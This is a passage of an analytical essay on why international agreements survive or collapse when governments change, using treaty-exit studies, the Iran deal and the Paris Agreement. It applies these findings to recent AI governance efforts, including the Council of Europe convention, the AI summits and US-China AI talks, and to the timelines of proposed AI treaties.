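The JCPOA is the main problem for Acton's argument, because Trump left it even though it had the most detailed text of the five. Its precise terms did make the damage easier to assess. The Arms Control Association could compare Iran's program with each limit and list the steps needed to return, which would be impossible with an undefined "status quo".

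### What leaving costs the country that leaves

The Iranian case suggests that a government that leaves an agreement will find it harder to get what it next wants from the same partner. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) tests whether this holds more generally, using treaties registered with the United Nations from 1945 to 2010. The data cover 2,579 treaties among several states and 74,255 ratifications. States left on their own, while others stayed bound, only 572 times. Schmidt studied the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, because one exit can encourage others.

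The study compares countries that belonged to the abandoned treaty with similar countries that did not, before and after each exit. Schmidt counted how often countries in each group joined other treaties that the departing state already belonged to. If the two groups' rates of joining followed parallel trends before the exit, the exit probably caused any gap that opened afterwards. This method, called difference-in-differences, also removes any general trend that affects both groups.

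In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer treaties alongside that state than the comparison group did. The gap was 5.3% after one year and peaked at 9.8% after four. A typical treaty had about 25 members, which ratified about 29 fewer treaties alongside the departing state over the seven years than the 368 they would otherwise have ratified.

Countries outside the abandoned treaty did not change their behavior. If breaking a commitment damaged a state's general reputation, we would expect them to react too, since every government can see a withdrawal. Schmidt argues that governments react mainly to their own experience of losing a partner. After the United States left the JCPOA, Rouhani said it had destroyed mutual trust, while Australia's prime minister expressed regret but noted that Trump had long promised to leave.

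The effect was larger when a major power left or when the treaty had many members. Leaving an economic or security treaty also reduced cooperation on other subjects, much more than leaving a human rights or environmental treaty did. In a second study, Schmidt finds that a state's exit pushes the remaining members to reform that treaty but hinders reform of other treaties.

These results apply only indirectly to the Iran deal, which was not a treaty and came after the data end. Ratifying an existing multilateral treaty is also much easier than negotiating with a rival over uranium and sanctions. The fall of about 8% is modest, and it doesn't measure how much harder it is to reach a new agreement with the partner that suffered most. The study also leaves out states that stopped complying without formally withdrawing, though doing so may cause more damage.

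Schmidt found that the effect was about as large when the state that withdrew changed leaders as when it did not. That fits Biden's experience, since Iran still demanded protection against what his successor might do. France was an exception. President Charles de Gaulle withdrew in 1966 from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces, and the other members then joined fewer treaties with France. Their cooperation with France had recovered by 1972, three years after de Gaulle left office.

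## What helps an agreement outlive the government that signed it

States rarely leave the treaties they join. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, exits equaled 0.5% to 1.3% of all ratifications on record by then. By 2004, states had left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded since 1945. Some exits were only administrative, such as leaving an old labor convention after ratifying its replacement.

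Exits from international organizations are rare too. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, and finds no recent increase. About 90% of threats to leave, such as Trump's threat to leave NAFTA, are not carried out. About half of the states that withdraw rejoin later. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, under President Reagan, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again on December 31, 2026.

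States are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have diverged from those of other members, or when they are losing power. A declining state has reason to press its demands now, because it will have less leverage later. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no consistent link between withdrawal and populist or nationalist governments, though researchers still disagree about nationalism.

The American withdrawals announced in January 2026 are a smaller break with this record than the list of 66 bodies suggests. Of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations that the United States belongs to, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. Most of the other listed bodies outside the UN are forums, funds and programs. The United States cannot withdraw from some of the listed UN bodies, such as the UN University,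 because they do not have states as members. It is staying in the organizations where it has most power, including the World Bank and the United Nations itself. But a simple count gives withdrawal from the climate convention no more weight than withdrawal from the timber organization.

### How typical are the Iran deal and the USMCA?

The American exit from the Iran deal and the dispute over the USMCA make broken agreements seem more common than they are, but counts of exits probably understate how often agreements are broken, at least for trade-style agreements.

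Neither case would appear in those counts. The Iran deal was not a treaty, and the United States has not left the USMCA. Helfer also excluded treaties between two states, which governments leave much more often. And many multilateral treaties require so little that no government has a reason to leave. A low exit rate across all treaties is therefore weak evidence that an agreement will last if it requires major sacrifices and the opposition has promised to abandon it.

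### New leaders and old promises

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examined what happened to military alliances when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. The handover from Obama to Trump would count as such a change, but the one from Trudeau to Carney would not, because they belong to the same party. After such a change, nondemocratic states were more likely to abandon an alliance early. Democracies were not noticeably more likely to do so, which suggests that replacing their leaders often need not make them unreliable partners.

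Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, attribute the difference to how democracies choose leaders and make policy. A leader who needs broad support has less reason to make drastic changes, and legislatures and other institutions limit what a new leader can do alone. They also found that democracies were more consistent in their UN votes and use of sanctions, but not in trade. However, McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found that trade between countries stayed fairly constant when democracies changed leaders and fell when autocracies did.

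Leeds and Mattes's explanation accounts fairly well for the American exit from the Iran deal, even though the exit seems to conflict with these findings. Institutions can restrain a new leader only if the leader needs their cooperation, and Trump could leave that deal without anyone's consent. A democracy's promise is probably more reliable when several institutions would have to agree to break it.

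Mattes discussed the changes from Obama to Trump to Biden in a 2023 interview titled *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*. The tariffs and withdrawals since 2025 are a harder test of the title's claim.

### Do treaties last longer than executive agreements?

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) examines whether the form of an American agreement affects how long it lasts. The data cover all 7,966 agreements reported from 1982 to 2012 in *Treaties in Force*, an official US list. About 5% were Article II treaties, and the rest were executive agreements in the broad sense, including those that Congress had approved or authorized.

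Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list, and used the same kind of Cox model that Moser and Rose applied to the length of trade talks. A typical treaty had a 15% chance of ending during the period, compared with 50% for a similar executive agreement. The gap remained after Nyarko allowed for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate, and also after Nyarko removed the 10% of executive agreements that had ended soonest, in case presidents had made these entirely on their own authority.

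Nyarko argues that a president who makes the effort to win two thirds of the Senate shows other countries that the promise is serious. If so, the advantage of treaties over executive agreements should be greatest when the Senate is hardest to win over. The model's estimates fit this prediction, but the difference is small. Treaties ended at about 27% of the rate of executive agreements when presidents had little support in the Senate, and at about 31% when they had more. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

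It is hard to tell whether the treaty form itself makes agreements last, mainly because presidents choose when to use it. If they use treaties for promises that both sides already expect to last, treaties will last longer even if the form makes no difference. Treaties often cover extradition and taxation, for example, and governments seldom want such arrangements to lapse after a few years.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, adds that many agreements end because the parties planned it. The United States made four agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967 to supply surplus farm products, changing the goods and quantities each time. Under Nyarko's method, the end of each one would count as a failure, although the cooperation continued. Among the 76 American agreements in Koremenos's sample, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have an end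 date.

Koremenos's objection is strong because Nyarko did not control for planned end dates, which could explain much of the gap. The study is also weak evidence about agreements like NAFTA, because its data do not distinguish the few deals that Congress approved after the talks from the many it had authorized in advance.

### Laws that carry out the agreement

A government can protect an agreement by writing its terms into domestic law, so that a successor has to change the law as well as leave the agreement. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer, 2019) examines whether leaving a treaty ends a state's obligations in both international and domestic law. Leaving does not necessarily end both. American lawyers, for example, disagreed about how leaving NAFTA would affect the tariff cuts that Congress had enacted.

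Courts sometimes require a government to get the legislature's consent before it leaves an agreement. South Africa's government gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled in February 2017 that it needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice the next month. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the British government needed an act of Parliament to begin leaving the European Union, which Parliament passed within two months.

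Requiring the legislature's approval to leave an agreement therefore matters only if the legislature might refuse. In the worked example on changes of government, the risk that an opposition government would leave cut a deal's expected life from 20 years to 6.7. If leaving also required approval from a legislature that would agree half the time, the expected life would rise to 10 years. If the new government always controlled the legislature, as it usually does in a parliamentary system, the requirement would add nothing.

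In 2007, Canada's opposition parties passed a law requiring the minority Conservative government to meet the country's Kyoto Protocol target. The government did not comply, and a court declined to make it do so. After the Conservatives won a majority in 2011, they repealed the law.

A law can also restrict withdrawal directly. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without either an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate. No president has tested this restriction, and a president might well dispute it, given the Justice Department's claims in 2020 about presidential power over treaties. Even an effective law protects only the terms it covers. The statute that put the USMCA into effect did not stop Trump from imposing tariffs under other statutes.

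### Notice periods

A notice period gives the other parties time to prepare or to offer changes. It can also delay an exit until after an election, as the Paris Agreement's notice period once did.

The Paris Agreement entered into force in November 2016. It barred parties from giving notice of withdrawal for three years and then required them to wait another year before leaving. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit could not take effect until November 4, 2020, the day after he lost the election. Biden rejoined, so the United States was out for only 107 days. By Trump's second term, the three-year bar had expired. He gave notice in January 2025, and the United States left a year later, with three years of his term remaining.

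If an agreement requires one year's notice, an American president can finish withdrawing before leaving office unless the notice comes in the last year of the term. A four-year notice period would always include a presidential election. Few organizations require that long, and most require six months to a year.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes an argument that a withdrawal clause and a long notice period could both attract members. The clause assures a government that it can leave if circumstances change, and the notice period assures it that the others cannot leave suddenly. However, governments might also hesitate to join an agreement that is so slow to leave.

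Notice periods have also given governments time to settle disputes. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets rules for international mail, because it considered the rates for packages from China too low. The members agreed to changes, and the United States stayed. In 2020 it gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization, but Biden canceled the notice before it took effect. Trump gave notice again in 2025, and the United States left.

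A state can stop cooperating during a notice period, even though it is still formally bound. In June 2017 Trump said the United States would immediately stop carrying out its commitments under the Paris climate agreement, more than three years before it could leave.

### Changing the terms without leaving

A government that can adjust an agreement it dislikes has less reason to abandon it. Most agreements allow some flexibility. The figures below come from a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, which Koremenos describes in *The Continent of International Law* and *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016).

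| Feature | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal clause | 70% |
| End date | More than half, including over 80% of economic agreements |
| Monitoring | Just over half |
| Procedure for settling disputes | About half |
| Escape clause | 19% |
| No withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date | About 6% |

An escape clause lets a party suspend some of its obligations for a time, for example by raising a tariff when imports surge. If the clause had no conditions, governments could use it whenever a promise became inconvenient, so some agreements require the other parties' approval. Koremenos sees such conditions as evidence that negotiators design these clauses to keep agreements stable. The design may be sensible, but the number of agreements that include a clause does not show how well it works.

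The international coffee agreements are a good example of planned revision. In 1962 exporting and importing countries wanted to stabilize coffee prices by giving each exporter a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They agreed on a fixed term, after which they would renegotiate. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos argues that the dispute over quotas would have been intractable if the first agreement had been permanent.

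Revision worked for coffee because the members were dividing something they all wanted to keep. It works less well when members disagree about the agreement's purpose. In 1959 Britain, Japan and the Netherlands threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission over its quotas. The commission adjusted its policies, Britain and Japan stayed, and the Netherlands left but returned in 1962. In 1982 the members agreed to stop commercial whaling. Japan spent decades trying to change that decision and announced its exit in 2018.

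A scheduled review can also give a dissatisfied government leverage, as the USMCA's review clause did in 2026.

### Groups that would lose from an exit

The safeguards described so far make leaving slower or harder. Spreading a deal's benefits among influential groups can also make a new government less willing to leave. In the worked example, if such groups reduced the opposition's chance of leaving from 80% to 20%, the deal's expected life would rise from 6.7 years to 13.3.

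The groups that defend an agreement need influence with the new government, not just with the one that signed. American corn growers were useful defenders of NAFTA in 2017 because many lived in states that had voted for Trump. The Iran deal had few such defenders because most American companies were still barred from trading with Iran. Boeing was an exception and had agreed to sell 80 aircraft to Iran's national airline, but it had delivered none when the United States left the deal.

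These groups take time to form. Many American exporters supported the Trans-Pacific Partnership, but it had not entered into force when Trump withdrew in January 2017, so no company had yet built a business on its terms. An agreement is probably easiest to abandon in its first years, and negotiators can reduce that risk by having some benefits start early.

Even large benefits may not be enough to protect a commitment. President Biden's 2022 climate law, which was central to meeting the American target under the Paris Agreement, subsidized clean energy. Most of the investment companies announced in response was in Republican-held districts, and 21 House Republicans publicly defended the tax credits in March 2025. That July, the Republican majority in Congress passed a bill that cut many of the credits but kept some. The bill also extended tax cuts the party wanted, which gave members another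 reason to vote for it.

### Members who can carry on alone

An agreement can survive a government's departure if the remaining members can keep it going. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that exits generally cause organizations to collapse. The risk of collapse is higher when a founding member leaves. Powerful members can also lead others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries followed by 2017.

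The Trans-Pacific Partnership and the Paris Agreement both survived an American exit, but in different ways:

| | Trans-Pacific Partnership | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitments | Specific tariff cuts and trade rules | Emissions targets that each country sets for itself |
| American exit | January 2017, before ratification | November 2020 and January 2026 |
| Response of the others | Revised the text and went ahead | Continued under the same text |
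| American return | None | February 2021 |

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016. To take effect by its main route, the agreement had to be ratified by at least six of them that together produced at least 85% of the group's economic output. The United States alone produced about 60%, so the remaining countries could not reach 85% after it withdrew.

The other eleven countries, led largely by Japan, wrote a new agreement that incorporated most of the old one. They suspended 22 provisions, many of them on intellectual property, which the United States had wanted and others had accepted reluctantly. They also dropped the test of economic size, so any six ratifications would bring the agreement into force. They signed it in March 2018, and it took effect for the first six countries that December.

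The lower threshold also helped the agreement survive changes of government in other countries. Malaysia elected a new government two months after signing and did not ratify until 2022. Chile ratified in December 2022, after a change of president. Both joined later without holding up the other countries, whereas under the old rule a delay by a large economy could have held up everyone. New Zealand's Labour Party had opposed the original text but supported the revised version after taking office in 2017.

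The eleven remaining countries lost access to the largest market, but they still benefited from one another's concessions. Their deal also put American exporters at a disadvantage. Japan charged a higher tariff on American beef than on Canadian beef until a separate US agreement with Japan took effect in 2020. This disadvantage gave the United States a reason to bargain, but not enough reason to rejoin.

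The Paris Agreement was easier to continue because each country sets its own emissions target and is not legally required to meet it. When the United States left, the other members did not have to renegotiate an exchange of concessions. But if a large emitter stops trying to cut emissions, the agreement can remain fully in force and achieve less.

These loose terms also make it easy to return. A government can rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days after submitting its acceptance, and Biden did so without asking the Senate. The American exit from the underlying climate convention could make the next return harder, because only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. The law review article *Rejoining Treaties* argues that the Senate's original consent usually remains valid after a president withdraws from a treaty. If courts accept this, a later president could rejoin without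 another vote.

Neither approach would have saved the Iran deal, because the benefits Iran most wanted depended on the United States. Negotiators need to ask which members the others could do without before relying on the number of members as a safeguard.

### When the danger changes

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Their governments argued that they might need mines to slow an invasion.

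The landmine treaty has some of the safeguards that critics of American withdrawals recommend. A departing state must explain its reasons and give six months' notice, and a state at war when the notice ends stays bound until the war is over. The five parliaments also voted on leaving, and Finland's voted 157 to 18 in favor.

These exits happened because politicians from both governing and opposition parties had changed their minds about the danger, not because a new government rejected its predecessor's policy. Requiring the legislature's approval therefore did not prevent them, but the procedures made each exit public and gave the other members warning. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the treaty.

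## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Most international agreements on AI are declarations or promises to keep talking. Governments reached them within about a year, and no legislature had to approve them. The main exception is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union.

| Agreement | Time needed to agree on it | Binding in international law |
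|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | About two years of drafting, after more than two years of preparation | Yes, for parties that ratify it, once it is in force |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Five months from the announcement of the summit | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | 11 months from the decision to create them | No duties for states |
| US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal, 2025 | Four months from the trade deal that preceded it | No |
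| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Four months from the decision to restart talks | No |

### The Council of Europe convention

A Council of Europe committee began studying the case for an AI treaty in 2019. Negotiators drafted the text from April 2022 to March 2024, and the organization's ministers adopted it that May. The drafting took 23 months, less than the 28-month average that Moser and Rose found for trade agreements, even though the European Union and 11 states outside the organization also took part.

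The convention was probably quick to draft because it leaves so much for each party to decide. Governments must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For all other companies, a party can either apply the convention's rules or deal with the risks by other means. The United States and several other non-European states pressed for that choice. The convention does not cover national defense, and parties need not apply it to work that protects national security. It also sets no limit on how capable an AI system may be.

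The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. It enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By mid-2025, a year after its adoption, no signatory had ratified it.

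President Biden's government signed the convention four months before he left office. The United States has not ratified it, so President Trump can abandon it without formally withdrawing.

### The summits and the United Nations

Britain announced in June 2023 that it would host a summit on AI safety. On November 1, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits or deadlines and required no inspections, so a government could support it without changing any policy.

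The Bletchley summit led to some practical work. Governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test advanced models.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments set more specific goals. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union planned to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. They wanted the proposals ready before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement.

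Companies did somewhat better than governments. Sixteen AI developers promised in Seoul to publish their own policies for managing severe risks by the Paris summit, and four more joined later. By March 2025, about a dozen of the 20 had published one. The promise was specific and had a deadline, so outsiders could easily see who had kept it. But each company wrote its own policy, which made the promise much easier to keep than a standard that governments had negotiated.

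The United Nations process is slower and includes every member state. In September 2024 its members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 without a vote. The panel has 40 experts who serve as individuals, and it summarizes evidence each year without recommending particular policies. It does not cover military AI. The Assembly scheduled the first two dialogue meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

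In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Under the WTO's consensus rule, the American objection alone could have stopped the panel. A majority vote prevented that, but it could not make the United States cooperate with the panel.

### What a new American president changed

Biden issued an executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The order was domestic policy, so no foreign government had legal grounds to object. But it had also been the main evidence that the United States would act on the risks it had recognized at Bletchley.

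Three weeks later, the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about 60 other countries supported. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused, saying the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain, too, had changed governments since Bletchley, but its Labour government kept the testing institute the Conservatives had created and renamed it the AI Security Institute.

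The American institute also stayed open. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission was to be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, assess security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, evaluate foreign models, and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. The center continued to work with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed testing agreements with the institute in 2024. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

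Trump also kept Biden's basic policy of denying China the most advanced AI chips, although he changed which chips it could buy. In May 2025 his administration scrapped a Biden rule that would have restricted chip sales to most of the world. By November 2026 the best chip that China could buy under license was Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

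The testing and the chip controls probably lasted because the new administration could use them for its own purposes. Testing helps it find security threats and assess Chinese competitors, and the controls serve its aim of staying ahead of China. Neither depended on an international promise. One change of administration is too little evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that an institution with useful staff can outlast the policy that created it, though with a different mission.

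At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Trump administration joined more than 80 countries in endorsing a declaration built around voluntary initiatives, though an American official there repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The number of countries endorsing these summit declarations grew from 28 at Bletchley to more than 80 in New Delhi, but the later texts dealt less with catastrophic risk, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of progress.

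### The American and Chinese talks

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint statement. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side raised American restrictions on its technology.

That November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words, but it was political and had no means of verification, and Biden had two months left in office. The Geneva talks had no second round. Trump and Xi did not decide to restart government talks on AI until May 2026, when they met in Beijing.

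On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks left out chip export controls and that China had not yet said whether it would accept. Xi was in Washington later that week, and by September 26 both governments had announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

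Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it. The Chinese version still called it AI.

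Like the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, the incident channel requires little of either side. The convention defines which accidents a state must report, but a week before the November summit ended, Bessent had said only that the channel was for serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government whose AI system had caused damage abroad might also stay silent to avoid blame or to hide what the system could do.

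A channel is useful only if both sides answer it. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. An AI channel could fail in the same way during the kind of crisis where it would matter most.

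### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the two governments held the round of talks they had planned for November. On November 10 Bessent said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders met for an hour on November 19.

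Neither government's account of that meeting mentions a formal round of the dialogue, the testing methods or any progress on the incident channel. In China's account, published in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", among other subjects. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

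The main result Bessent reported was an agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which he described to the television channel CNBC on November 20. This would go well beyond the Lima commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing the agreement in different ways, once as requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and once as applying only to launching a "major military operation".

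The difference matters because under the second version, an army could let AI systems choose targets on their own once a human had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also vague, since a person who approves hundreds of an AI system's recommendations an hour is involved in each decision but may control very few of them. The United States and China have not published a shared text on this commitment, and the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention an agreement on military AI. Iran and the European governments disagreed about what Iran had promised in 2003 even though they had a joint statement.

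### A dialogue inside the trade talks

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Using this mechanism has practical advantages, because senior officials already meet there regularly and both governments want the trade talks to continue.

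It also exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes. The current trade truce lasts until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Leaving chips out of the talks made the September agreement possible, much as leaving out missiles did for the Iran deal. But chips are what China most wants from the United States on AI, so the two governments have set aside the subject that would give them the most to bargain over.

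Neither side has publicly ended the AI dialogue since the new chip restrictions, possibly because it has not yet required either of them to give anything up.

### Technology deals tied to trade

The United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on September 18, 2025, during Trump's state visit. The memorandum covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, and includes cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes. Under its terms, it is not legally binding, and its operation depends on substantive progress in carrying out the May 2025 trade deal.

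In December 2025 news organizations reported that the United States had suspended the technology deal because it was dissatisfied with Britain's progress on trade issues, including food standards and a tax on digital services. Negotiators had postponed these issues to finish the five-page trade deal quickly, and disagreement over them stalled cooperation on AI after only three months. Neither country had changed governments, and the United States did not have to give notice or accuse Britain of breaking a rule.

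American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain around the time of the signing. Those plans did not formally depend on the memorandum, so its suspension did not cancel them. This limited the harm to Britain, but it also gave the companies little reason to lobby for the memorandum.

Some technology deals resemble trade agreements. In May 2025 the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of advanced AI chips, and the Emirates promised investment in the United States and measures to keep the chips from reaching China. American officials took about five months to approve the first exports, partly because they wanted firmer plans for the investment. Each side could withhold something specific, which gave the other a reason to keep its promises. But such deals mainly regulate who gets the technology and do little to limit what anyone builds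 with it.

### What the quick deals gain and lose

Speed is an advantage when the technology changes within months. If the Council of Europe's drafters had tried to set detailed limits for AI models in April 2022, they would have started before ChatGPT existed. Governments can address a new danger in their next declaration or dialogue, while the parties to a treaty would usually have to amend it.

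Informal deals can also include governments that would not accept binding rules. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September summit that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement. She argued that they could give their officials political room to cooperate by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy also see value in regular contact before an emergency (*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). This is plausible, since officials who already know each other can interpret an alert more easily. But the benefit is hard to measure because nobody can observe the misunderstandings it prevents.

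Governments have given up very little in their AI agreements so far. One possible explanation comes from Fearon's model, which predicts vague declarations when governments expect the other side to cheat on anything stricter. For the United States, a simpler explanation fits at least as well, that the government does not want limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Better monitoring might overcome a fear of cheating, but it would not persuade a government that opposes limits anyway.

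Quick deals also depend heavily on the people who made them. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the new working groups and crisis channels as an attempt to make relations more durable, according to ABC News. But in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", Ng reports. Trump's successor could drop the AI dialogue without notice, as easily as Trump dropped Biden's executive order.

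The same informality makes these arrangements easy to restart. Biden and Trump held very different views on AI, yet both agreed to talks with China and to some form of human control over weapons. China had given up nothing in return for the first talks, so it did not demand compensation when they lapsed, whereas Iran did after the United States left the nuclear deal.

Earlier agreements are mixed evidence on whether modest deals lead to stricter ones. Governments followed the 1992 climate convention with a 1997 treaty that set binding emissions targets, although the United States never ratified it. They banned some nuclear tests in 1963 and left a full ban for later, but the full ban is still not in force.

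## What the record means for proposed AI treaties

Some researchers want governments to go beyond dialogues and limit advanced AI by treaty. Whether a treaty could arrive in time depends as much on how fast AI advances as on how fast diplomats work. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed its development. In a debate the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is the more demanding milestone, so the two forecasts differ by less than the 13 years between their dates.

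If talks began in December 2026 and lasted as long as earlier ones, they would end on these dates:

| Earlier case | Time taken | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention, from accident to adoption | 5 months | May 2027 |
| USMCA, from first talks to deal | 13 months | January 2028 |
| Council of Europe AI convention, drafting only | 23 months | November 2028 |
| Average trade agreement, from announcement of talks to deal | 28 months | April 2029 |
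| NAFTA, from proposal to entry into force | 43 months | July 2030 |
| Iran nuclear deal, from first European agreement to final text | Almost 12 years | 2038 |
| WTO fisheries agreement, from first talks to entry into force | Almost 24 years | 2050 |

Slower progress in AI would make a treaty easier to conclude in time, but it would also give new governments more chances to drop it. If the AI Futures Project is right, only a deal as simple as the nuclear accident convention would be ready in 2027, and opponents of AI treaties can fairly say that negotiation is too slow. If Erdil is right, governments could take as long as they did over NAFTA and still have almost a decade left, but the treaty would have to survive the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

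Governments that accept Erdil's view still have some reason to hurry, because Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

Forecasts also change faster than governments negotiate. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports little further change in August, but the November forecasts were much shorter. If a government began 28 months of talks based on one forecast, that forecast would probably change before the talks ended.

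An agreement could also postpone the deadline. The 2027 forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so a short informal pause might give negotiators time, much as the 2013 interim deal froze most of Iran's program during the talks. The two sides would still have to agree on what each must stop.

### Where the trade and Iran comparisons fit

An AI treaty could start with far fewer parties than a global trade round. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) centers its draft agreement on the United States and China because most advanced AI development happens there. In Moser and Rose's data, two-party trade talks concluded much faster than larger ones.

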